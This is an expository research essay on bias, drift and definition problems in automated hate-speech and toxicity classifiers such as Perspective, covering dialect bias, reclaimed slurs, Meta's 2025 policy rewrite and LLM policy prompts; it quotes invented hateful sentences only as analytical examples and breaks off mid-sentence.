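### Five datasets and one spelling

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-counting model on each of five datasets and ran the models on millions of unlabelled tweets. The model trained on the 2017 data classified 17.3% of tweets by users of mainly Black-aligned language as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets by users of mainly white-aligned language. The model trained on Founta's data classified 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. Even the model trained on data labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice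 as often as white-aligned ones.

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the gaps reflect only how often the models flagged each group's tweets. People in one group might swear or insult each other more. To check this, the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same word. For the n-word spelt with a final "a", which Black Americans often use innocuously, the gaps mostly shrank and some reversed. The model trained on the 2017 data classified 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets containing the word as hate speech, against 64.5% of white-aligned ones. But for tweets containing "bitch", the model trained on Founta's data predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for Black-aligned tweets as for white-aligned ones. Differences in vocabulary probably explain some, but not all, of the original gap.

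The way researchers collect tweets may also contribute. The 2017 dataset came from a search for terms in a lexicon, some of which are common in African-American English. The search therefore brought in many tweets in the dialect that contained words raters were likely to find offensive.

### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues also tested whether knowing more about the writer would change raters' labels. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the text, another was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was told the writer's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African-American English.

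| What raters saw | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The text | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The text and the likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The text and the writer's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Every difference from the first row is statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%.

The experiment shows that raters' labels depend on what they believe about the writer. It is weaker evidence that raters recognise harmless speech once they know the dialect, because they also read in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them and are considered harmless in African-American English. Some raters may simply have followed this advice, and Sap and colleagues add that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the raters were white. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022)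 warns that telling raters about a writer's race can sometimes strengthen their prejudices.

Raters' beliefs may also matter. In the later study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives tended to rate posts in the dialect as more offensive. But an unprejudiced rater could still misread a greeting in a dialect she doesn't speak.

### "I am a gay man"

Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity model gave high scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw had used for training. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, so the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was roughly

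0.096 × 3 / 0.5 = 58%.

In that collection, the word was good evidence of abuse because so many of the people who wrote it were insulting someone. The model had too few other examples to learn when the word was harmless.

Dixon and colleagues tried to repair the model by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to its training data. The passages contained the affected words, and there were enough of them that texts containing each word were toxic about as often as texts in general. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

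To test the models, they put 51 identity words into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". An unbiased model would have about the same error rate for every word. They added up the differences between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate, and the total fell by 29% after the repair. The random passages didn't reduce it. The repaired model was as good as the original at ranking ordinary comments. Most of the unevenness remained, however, and the method could help only with words on the list.

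Two years later, Google researchers still used this kind of error as their main example. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. One of the paper's remedies, called blindness, hides which identity a comment mentions from the model. The model would then treat the two sentences alike, but it couldn't apply a definition that protects only some groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments labelled for the identities they mention, so researchers no longer had to rely on templates.

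The harm from these errors depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that deleting high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss gay life on the site. If moderators instead checked every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" would appear sooner than other harmless comments.

### Repairing a model without new labels

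Adding text is a fairly easy fix when the errors involve a short list of words. Errors on dialect are harder to correct because dialect affects grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training to discourage a model from using signs of the dialect when it predicts abuse. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues describe the resulting gains in fairness as small and test other methods on Founta's tweets.

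One method trains a second model alongside the main one. The second model receives only the estimated dialect as input, which encourages the main model to rely on other features. Another method discards examples that a model classifies easily, because it may be getting them right through superficial cues. A third method changes some of the labels. The language model GPT-3 rewrites tweets in African-American English as white-aligned English, and if a classifier labels the rewritten version harmless, the original is relabelled as harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels.

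| Method | F1 | False positives on African-American English | Flagged tweets by Black authors | Flagged tweets by white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Second model that sees only dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Training on the hard third of the data | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on the hard examples reduced false positives on the dialect but not the racial disparity. Without any repair, the model flagged tweets by Black authors 1.74 times as often as tweets by white authors. The ratio was 1.84 with the hard examples and 1.53 with relabelling. The last two columns come from tweets whose authors had stated their race, but nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the results can't show how large the ratio should be.

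Zhou and colleagues also tried to stop a model from relying on swear words. This cut false positives on tweets with swearing from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall F1 fell from 92.3 to 85.6. Swearing predicted the raters' labels, so a model that ignored it matched them less well. Some of the labels were probably wrong. For example, raters had marked as toxic a tweet whose writer complained that she was so annoying she pissed herself off.

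Relabelling worked best, which suggests that the labels were a large part of the problem. But the method assumes that a tweet and its translation are equally toxic. In one case GPT-3 replaced the n-word with "guy" and the classifier then passed the tweet, so the method treated the original word as harmless in that setting. This is plausible for many tweets in the dialect, and the researchers agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 changes. They still warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African-American English.

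### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them by using it as a friendly or proud name for themselves. "Queer" is the most successful example. LGBTQ people also use insults that help them cope with hostility from outsiders. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) call this "mock impoliteness" and warn that automated tools may overlook its purpose.

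In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) mention that the toxicity model behind the *New York Times* comment section ranked tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. The comparison is a little unfair because the model scored rudeness, and drag queens often write impolitely while white nationalists can be polite. But it shows that such a score would be a bad measure of hate.

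To study reclaimed slurs, Dorn and colleagues collected tweets by non-binary people that used a slur without apparent malice but that an existing classifier had scored as highly toxic. They turned these into 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [SLUR] friendships are soooo important", and filled each gap with different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary raters then judged the results twice, supposing first that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets and then that the writer didn't. They also noted whether the text suggested that the writer was a member.

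Five language models did worst on posts whose text suggested that the writer belonged to the targeted group, with an F1 of at most 0.24. Flagging every post would have scored about the same if 14% of them were harmful, and the templates were difficult by design, since one classifier had already misclassified them. Still, the text contained the clue the models needed, and they seem to have made little use of it. Asking them to reason step by step about the writer's identity brought only limited improvement.

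The study is less useful for showing that the same words can be harmful from one person and harmless from another, because the definition given to the raters already made the verdict depend on the speaker. Under that definition, a post is harmful if someone outside the group uses a slur pejoratively. This matches how many people use these words, but the raters didn't reach it independently.

### Quoted abuse and paired sentences

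Suppose someone answers the remark about cyclists with "Anyone who writes 'cyclists are parasites' should be ashamed." The reply repeats the insult to condemn it. Philosophers say that the first writer used the words and the second only mentioned them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech, but Teaching the Distinction Helps* (Gligorić et al., 2024) reports that even recent language models often missed this difference and so labelled replies to hate speech as hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective made the same error. Those affected are often people trying to defend the group under attack.

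An ordinary test set may contain too few such replies for anyone to notice the errors. HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) deals with this by setting hateful sentences beside harmless ones with similar wording. Khurana and colleagues used it to test models against their definitions. The invented sentences below follow several of HateCheck's contrasts.

| Contrast | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
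| Use and mention | "Migrants are vermin." | "Saying 'migrants are vermin' is disgusting." |
| Negation | "Nobody should ever trust a migrant." | "Nobody should ever hate a migrant." |
| Swearing | "I fucking hate migrants." | "I fucking love this town." |
| Protected and unprotected targets | "Migrants are scum." | "Estate agents are scum." |

A program that flagged every sentence containing "migrant" would get the middle column right, but it would also wrongly flag every sentence in the last column that mentions migrants. Testing on both columns therefore shows whether a model can tell hatred from its opposite or only reacts to the topic. Röttger and colleagues found that the models they tested, including Perspective, relied heavily on particular words and often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that quoted hate.

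Readers can label most of HateCheck's sentences without knowing the speaker or seeing the conversation. A model that flags the condemnation of "vermin" has failed to use information in the sentence itself. The last row is an exception because its label depends on whether the definition of a protected group includes estate agents.

### Showing models the conversation or the speaker

Perspective took a short text without its context, and Hartmann and colleagues note that it scored only the first 501 characters. If missing context causes many errors, showing raters and models the surrounding conversation should reduce them.

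In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?*, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) tested how context affects toxicity judgments of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Context made some comments seem more toxic to raters and others less. In one of their experiments, about 5% of comments received the opposite label when raters couldn't see the context. The researchers also tried several ways of giving classifiers the context, but found no evidence that it improved their accuracy.

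Despite this result, context may still be important for the comments that depend on it. If context changes 5% of labels, a model that used it perfectly would be at most five percentage points more accurate than one that ignored it but was otherwise perfect. A real model also has few such cases to learn from. About 50 in 1,000 comments would change, some becoming more toxic in context and some less, for different reasons.

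The previous comment matters more when the task is to tell hate speech from counter-speech. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu and colleagues (2022) had raters sort Reddit comments into hate speech, counter-speech and neither. Showing raters the previous comment changed their judgement of most comments, and models that also received it did significantly better. For example, someone who writes "That's disgusting" may be condemning a slur or a couple holding hands.

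The value of context depends on the comments tested and the questions asked about them. A newspaper with quiet comment sections might gain little from context on average but a good deal under articles about migration, where people quote and answer each other. Information about the speaker may be harder for models to use than the previous comment, judging by the small improvements Dorn and colleagues found.

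### Language models trained on filtered text

A classifier's errors can also affect programs not used for moderation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have reported removing text flagged by Perspective from the data used to train language models. If Perspective flags harmless African-American English, the filtering removes those examples from the training data.

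The effect on quantity may be small. Suppose that Black authors write 5% of a collection, and that a filter removes 12.6% of their text and 7.2% of everyone else's, the rates at which the unrepaired model of Zhou and colleagues flagged tweets. Their share of the remaining text is

(5 × 0.874) / (5 × 0.874 + 95 × 0.928) = 4.7%.

The filter would most often remove texts in which people use a strong word affectionately or tell others about an insult, and a model needs these texts to learn that such uses exist.

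In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of several methods for making a language model's output less toxic, including further training on text that a classifier had rated non-toxic. The models' performance fell more on African-American English and text that mentions minorities than on white-aligned English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to misleading associations in the toxicity datasets, such as the link between dialect and the label "toxic". Researchers might not notice the loss if they evaluated the finished model with Perspective again, because a model that avoids the dialect would score well.

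It is unclear how often current models still make these errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) argues that moderation penalises dialect and identity, but its evidence for this comes from studies published between 2018 and 2022, which mostly tested small models trained on one or two datasets, or early versions of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite much of the same research on dialect. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

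The clearest improvement is that newer models can read the previous comment and a description of the speaker along with the text, which Perspective couldn't. Gligorić and colleagues also reduced errors on quoted abuse by explaining the difference between use and mention to the model. A current model will probably recognise that "Saying 'migrants are vermin' is disgusting" isn't an attack on migrants. It is less certain that it can recognise a friendly insult in a dialect that its training data partly excluded. Older results can't settle this, so it would be more informative to repeat the tests by Dorn and colleagues and by Sap, Card and colleagues on current models, with raters who speak the dialect.

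### Poor data or missing speakers

The models may make all these errors because they learned superficial cues from their training data. Alternatively, whether a word such as "offensive" applies may depend so much on who is speaking to whom that nobody could tell from the text alone.

Poor data is the better explanation for the errors on identity words. "I am a gay man" is harmless whoever writes it, and adding harmless examples to the training data reduced the error. The failures on quoted abuse seem to have the same cause, since the quotation marks and the condemnation are in the text. Much of the dialect bias probably does too, because someone who knows African-American English can tell from the sentence alone that "I saw his ass yesterday" isn't an insult.

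More labelled examples can't solve the problem when the same sentence deserves different verdicts. Suppose that an identically worded post greeting someone with a slur appears 100 times, 80 times between friends who have reclaimed the slur and 20 times from strangers who mean it as abuse. A classifier given only the text must treat all 100 posts alike, so it either misses the 20 attacks or deletes the 80 friendly greetings. A million more examples would help it estimate how often the post is abusive, but wouldn't help it identify which posts are.

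This limit may have nothing to do with the evaluative side of the word. "I'll see you there" can be a promise or a threat depending on who sends it, and a program would have the same difficulty telling which. Somebody could describe who the speaker is and how the two people know each other without condemning anything. Hare could therefore accept everything in these experiments and say that the description has to cover the speaker as well as the words. The errors are only weak evidence for shapelessness, because they come from programs that never received the relevant facts.

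Even with those facts, some cases would remain disputed. Of the four raters in Dorn's study who described themselves, all identified with "queer" but only two with "dyke". A gay man who hates a reclaimed slur may be hurt when another gay man greets him with it, and knowing both men's identities wouldn't settle whether the greeting was offensive. This kind of disagreement seems to come more from different values than from a lack of information.

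To tell a reclaimed slur from an attack, a newspaper might have to record which of its readers are gay, transgender or Black, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that such records put the most vulnerable people at risk. Readers could volunteer the information, but someone who wanted to post slurs could then falsely claim to belong to the group. For the hardest cases, a moderator who knows the regular commenters may be more useful than a database of their identities.

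## Changes over time in words, policies and models

A classifier is trained on data that end on a particular day, so it won't detect when regular commenters later start using a word in a new way, though a moderator who knows them will notice. People may also begin to write about new things in new words, and raters may come to judge the same words differently. The platform may rewrite its rule, or the company that runs the classifier may replace the model without changing its name. Any of these changes can make old labels or scores differ from new ones, but only some of the differences are due to mistakes.

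### New words and new topics

Researchers usually test a classifier on randomly chosen comments from the same period as its training data, so they cannot see whether it gets worse over time. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, avoided this problem by using comments from one of Germany's largest newspapers. The newspaper's community managers check every comment before publication, and rejected about 17,000 of the 256,000 submitted between November 2018 and June 2020.

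The researchers trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments, one using comments from only the first year and the other using comments from the whole period. They then tested both on other comments from the last eight months. The first classifier had an overall F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632, and the gap grew over time.

| Month of the test comments | F1, trained on the first year | F1, trained on the whole period | Gap |
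|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The jump in March coincides with the pandemic. "Corona" appeared 123 times in comments from January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in those from March and April. The classifiers relied on the frequency of words and word pairs, so one trained on earlier comments could not use the word.

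Old training data explain only part of the decline. Between November and June, the first classifier's score fell by 0.182. The second was trained partly on recent comments, but its score still fell by 0.121. About two thirds of its training comments were old, which may account for some of that loss. The managers may also have changed what they rejected. Computer scientists call a change in the incoming comments "virtual" drift, and a change in which comments count as abusive "real" drift. Justen and colleagues think virtual drift is more likely in moderation, but their only labels were the managers' decisions.

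Another of their experiments supports this view. They divided the data into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later comments but hardly at all on earlier ones. If the managers' standard had changed, a classifier trained on recent decisions should have done badly on old comments too. New vocabulary would lower F1 only on later comments, because people who write about the latest news still use the previous year's words.

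Other researchers have measured losses of very different sizes. Justen and colleagues report that Florio and colleagues (2020) tested two Italian models on tweets from six successive months, and that the models' F1 scores fell by 0.227 and 0.284 over that period. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) found a smaller loss in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, which used Waseem and Hovy's tweets. They trained ten language models on tweets up to 3 March 2015 and tested them on tweets from the next eleven days. Accuracy averaged 4.5 points lower than when the training data included tweets from those days. The earlier tweets also contained a smaller share of hate speech, and correcting for this reduced the loss but did not remove it.

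Ushio and Camacho-Collados ran the same comparison on other tasks. Models lost 2.4 points at recognising names and none at judging whether a tweet was positive or negative. The losses therefore weren't confined to evaluative tasks, since judging sentiment arguably involves evaluation and recognising names doesn't. They suspect that names and events are responsible, because people had collected the hateful tweets by searching for particular events.

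Retraining on new comments is the obvious remedy, and it probably works best if the old ones are kept. In *ParsHate* (2026), a set of Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022, a model trained on all the years together performed more consistently than models trained on a single year, which had less data. *Hatevolution* (2025) points out that most of this research used fairly small models. The performance of current language models may change differently over time, although they can't have learnt coded words invented after their training ended.

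### Wider concepts and rarer examples

Raters might come to apply "toxic" or "hateful" more widely even if nobody wrote differently. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that many concepts of harm have expanded, which he called "concept creep". *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) cites him on concepts including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice. It adds that Webster's dictionary defined aggression in 1960 as "an unprovoked attack or invasion", whereas the concept can now include asking people where they are from. A dictionary entry is a poor record of how people talked, so the comparison may exaggerate the change.

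People also disagree about whether such widening is a fault. Levari and colleagues note that some attribute it to political correctness and others to a social awakening. Someone who takes the second view can object that "creep" suggests an accident. A man who hit his wife in 1900 was abusing her even if his neighbours didn't call it abuse, so people who began to call it that were correcting a mistake about what the word had always applied to. It is harder to say whether applying a widened term to asking a colleague where she comes from also corrects a mistake.

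If the meaning of "toxic" has broadened, raters today would label more comments toxic than raters ten years ago would have, given the same set. A newspaper that combined old and new labels would be training its model on two different standards. A researcher who compared labels from the two periods could wrongly report that debate had become more toxic, when only the raters' use of the word had changed.

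Levari and colleagues investigated whether people widen a concept when examples of it become rarer. In their first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. In further experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about the change, told them to be consistent or offered them money for it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed.

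The same thing happened with ethical judgements. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

A moderator could be in a similar position. Suppose the newspaper installs a filter that removes threats and slurs before she sees them. The remark that cyclists are parasites may then be the worst comment in her queue, and she may reject it even though she allowed it a year earlier. The mix of comments in a dataset might also affect how raters label them. Most tweets in Davidson's collection were offensive or hateful, so raters may have let mild insults pass that they would have marked if the other tweets had been questions about library opening times.

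Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of cancerous blood cells, the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. None of these experiments used comments, so it is unclear which way a moderator's standard would drift. The newspaper could test this by mixing some of last year's comments into her queue. If her verdicts on them changed in a consistent direction, the cause would be her standard and not the readers' language.

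### Meta's rule before and after January 2025

A platform can also change the standard deliberately. On 7 January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". Both the old policy and the current one, Meta's *Hateful conduct*, prohibit direct attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Both sort these attacks into two tiers and protect migrants only from those in Tier 1, the more serious tier. The table shows how the two texts apply to some invented posts.

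| Post | Old rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Migrants are cockroaches." | Banned | Banned |
| "Migrants are thieves." | Banned | Apparently allowed, since Tier 1 now covers only serious crimes |
| "I can't stand Catholics." | Banned | No longer on the list of banned attacks |
| "Catholics are mentally ill." | Banned | Banned |
| "Gay people are mentally ill." | Banned | Expressly allowed |
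| "Women should be kept out of the army." | Banned | Expressly allowed |

Meta also dropped its bans on denying that a group exists and on comparing women to household objects. It moved allegations of dirtiness to Tier 2, which doesn't protect migrants. This may explain why the internal guidance that The Intercept (2025) obtained lists "Immigrants are grubby, filthy pieces of shit" as allowed.

Some verdicts in the table are uncertain. Meta still promises in its introduction to the policy to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust", which might cover the post about Catholics. The Independent also notes that the public text only summarises the detailed rules that Meta's moderators follow, so a ban could be removed from one but remain in the other.

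Meta said it was lifting restrictions on frequently debated political subjects, such as immigration and gender. It argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. It also estimated that 10% to 20% of its daily removals were mistakes. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, reported these reasons and welcomed the changes. The estimate is a better argument for careful enforcement than for a new rule, although moderators may make fewer mistakes with a simpler rule.

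GLAAD replied in *Meta and Mark Zuckerberg Remove Long-Standing Anti-LGBTQ Hate Speech Policies* that the changes, together with the end of Meta's fact-checking programme, made its platforms unsafe. The digital rights organisation EFF objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, mainly to allow more speech against LGBTQ people. The policy gives some support to this objection, because Meta made an exception for allegations of mental illness only when they are based on gender or sexual orientation, even though politicians argue about religion too.

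Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, responded in April 2025. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised the changes as "announced hastily", found no public information about whether Meta had first examined their effects on human rights, and asked Meta to assess and report on those effects. In a separate decision, the Board objected to the word "transgenderism" in the new text, arguing that a rule must be neutral to be legitimate. The Board's policy recommendations aren't binding. In March 2026 Meta was still "assessing feasibility", according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning*, and the word remains in the current policy.

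The rewriting didn't affect the outcomes of the eleven cases the Oversight Board decided that April, and the Board has continued to find violations that Meta missed. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board ordered the removal of a deepfake as hate speech against refugees. Its members also disagree about how to apply the rule. In one of the April cases, a majority found that a German post generalised immigrants as gang rapists, while a minority thought the post didn't say this of all or most immigrants.

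### Labels made under an old rule

Suppose that a company trained a classifier on Meta's old rule, and that in a test set of 1,000 posts, 200 broke it. If the new rule allows 60 of those 200 and bans nothing that used to be allowed, a classifier that had learnt the old rule perfectly would still flag all 200. Its precision would fall overnight from 100% to

140 / 200 = 70%.

More training data with the old labels wouldn't help. Tests against the old labels would still give the classifier a perfect score, so the company has to relabel the test set even if it can change the classifier by editing a prompt.

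A short program could find most of the 60 if the raters recorded feature labels for the kind of attack and target. If they recorded only verdicts, somebody would have to reread all 200 posts.

Whether the old labels are wrong also depends on what they were for. "Gay people are mentally ill" no longer breaks Meta's rule, but that doesn't affect whether the post is hateful. A researcher who treats the old labels as judgements about hate speech can keep using them if they were right to begin with. A fall in violations after January 2025 would not be evidence that people had become less hateful.

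### Perspective's silent retraining

Meta publishes a log of its changes, but Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective without naming the versions separately, and said it couldn't notify users of every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the consequences by rescoring old texts.

They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators scored sentences with Perspective before September 2020, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and split each one in two. A language model gets the first half as a prompt, and Perspective scores the model's continuation.

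| | Scores published in 2020 | Scores from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring at least 0.75 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The label changed from toxic to non-toxic for roughly 10,000 prompts, and from non-toxic to toxic for 232. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but the fall calculated from their counts is 46%.

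Some of the fall may be a selection effect. High scores are rare in ordinary web text, so a set built to contain 25,000 of them will include many sentences that the old version happened to overrate. Almost any other version would score those lower, even if it were just as strict overall. But selection can't explain all of the fall, because scores also fell for text that had not been chosen for its high scores. One method for making language models less toxic had a published worst-case toxicity of 33.2%, which is the average of the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt. A few months later, the same continuations came to 23.6%, and the researchers found no announcement explaining the difference.

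Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the continuations in HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models and added new ones over time. Each model kept the score it received when it was added, so older scores came from older versions of Perspective. Although HELM was only about six months old, rescoring changed the share of toxic continuations for 13 models and the rank of 24, since a model's rank also depends on other models' scores. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share of toxic text fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models barely moved in the ranking.

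Comparisons across versions of Perspective usually favour the newer method. If a researcher scores a new method today but copies an older method's score from a paper, the new method may look less toxic only because Perspective has become more lenient. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring every text in a comparison. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of sentences and rescore it whenever they add a model.

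### After the closure

These checks were possible because Perspective was still running. Once Jigsaw closes it at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to rescore the texts behind an old result with it or score new ones, such as a pair of sentences in a dialect that nobody has tested. A researcher who reads that a language model's output was rated 9% toxic in 2022 won't be able to find out whether the same output would have been rated 6% toxic a year later.

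Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it scored them and compare new classifiers with it. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to fetch from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. The scores were also collected late in Perspective's history, so earlier versions' scores are available only where somebody published them at the time. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and its guidelines for raters.

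Moving to another company's service could lead to the same problem. OpenAI's moderation tool is also free, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its model may change while the name stays the same. They recommend models that researchers can download and keep.

### When a change is a correction

Keeping the same model prevents unannounced changes, but its measurements can become invalid as language changes. Suppose a political scientist has used the same classifier since 2015 to find out whether debate is getting ruder. It misses insults coined since then, and it may flag words that have become harmless, as "sick" and "wicked" did when people began to use them as praise. The classifier remains perfectly reliable, but it increasingly measures how much people still use the insults of 2015 rather than how rude they are.

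Statisticians have a similar difficulty with inflation. A price index based on what households bought in 1980 would be a poor measure of the cost of living now, so they update the basket of goods. They can join the old and new series by pricing both baskets for a while. Researchers could do the same with a classifier by running both versions on the same texts before retiring the old one. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs change quickly and early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, but Perspective's users had no period in which they could run the old and new versions side by side.

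Whether the standard should change depends partly on its purpose. Levari and colleagues think that a shopper who can't find yellow bananas may reasonably count a speckled one as ripe, but that a police officer in a peaceful town shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault. Likewise, a newspaper whose readers have become more polite may decide to count milder comments as "toxic", whereas the political scientist needs the standard to stay the same.

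When a concept is contested, people will also disagree about which revisions are improvements. Gallie expected such concepts to change with circumstances, and each side in a dispute will see a change in its own direction as progress. Almost everyone can accept an update that teaches a classifier the new sense of "sick". But Meta's supporters and critics can't reach that kind of agreement about whether the company was right to allow posts that call gay people mentally ill, because they disagree about what the rule should protect.

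Nobody knows how many of the 10,000 prompts that stopped being scored as toxic had been scored wrongly before. Pozzobon and colleagues compared one version's scores with another's, so their counts don't show which version was closer to people's judgements. Raters could still label a sample of the prompts after the closure, but they would apply today's standards and might find a prompt harmless that raters in 2020 would have found toxic.

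## Language models that are given the definition in a prompt

Perspective had one definition of toxicity built in, and a newspaper that disagreed with it could change little except the threshold. Once Jigsaw closes the service, the newspaper could switch to a language model and write its own definition. A policy prompt is a written definition or rule given to a language model when it classifies text.

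### From a trained category to a written rule

A conventional classifier receives only the comment it has to classify. In 2024, Nghiem and colleagues trained a model on definitions as well as labels, but it received a blank in place of the definition when it classified a new comment. Editing the definition therefore could not have changed its classifications.

A policy prompt gives the model the rule, the comment and the permitted answers. Suppose the newspaper's rule is "Flag a comment if it demeans people because of their race, religion, nationality or sexual orientation. Complaints about government policy are allowed." The program adds the comment that migrants get the council flats and asks the model to answer "flag" or "allow".

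A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the program can compare the two permitted answers. If "flag" has a probability of 0.2 and "allow" has 0.6, the score for "flag" is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

SemIf, one of the systems tested in *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), gets its scores from an ordinary language model in roughly this way. Other systems have had special training. Samidh Chakrabarti, Dave Willner and colleagues trained CoPE, a nine-billion-parameter model, to label text under whatever policy is supplied with the text.

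If the editors later decide that the remark about council flats is unacceptable, they can add a sentence to the prompt saying that claims about migrants taking public housing count as demeaning. The model then judges new comments under that rule, and nobody has to relabel the old ones. The editors still need fresh labels for testing. Paschalides and colleagues recommend a sample labelled under the platform's own policy, which takes much less work than labelling a training set.

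A prompt can also require the model to explain its label. In *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025), the model gets a post, the possible labels and their definitions, and writes an explanation along with its label. The explanation may help a moderator, but it is weak evidence of why the model chose the label. The researchers also had two small models write explanations for wrong labels, to use as bad examples in training, and the models did so. A model may therefore write a convincing explanation for a label it got wrong.

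### Whether the definition decides the verdict

A language model has already learnt a notion of hate before anyone gives it a policy. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) lists a definition from Google's Gemini in which hate speech attacks people "based on things they can't control", such as race or religion. But many people have changed their religion, and a newspaper might want to protect religion for some other reason. If the policy differs from the model's notion, either could determine the verdict.

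Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT with crowdworkers on comments about political news and found that the two agreed about 80% of the time. ChatGPT's answers were consistent with the definitions it was given, although it treated "hateful" and "offensive" as kinds of "toxic". *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) varied the definition given to three models and concluded that they relied more on their own knowledge than on the definition. Fuller definitions improved Llama 3's results but worsened those of a Mistral model.

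Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, ran a larger test with nine models and five datasets on toxicity and hate speech. Without a definition, the models matched the datasets' labels 80.3% of the time on average. With the dataset's own definition they matched 82.0%. This small gain hides a larger number of changes, because the definition altered 11.3% of the answers. Every answer was yes or no, so each change either corrected a mistake or introduced one. If c is the share corrected and i the share introduced, then

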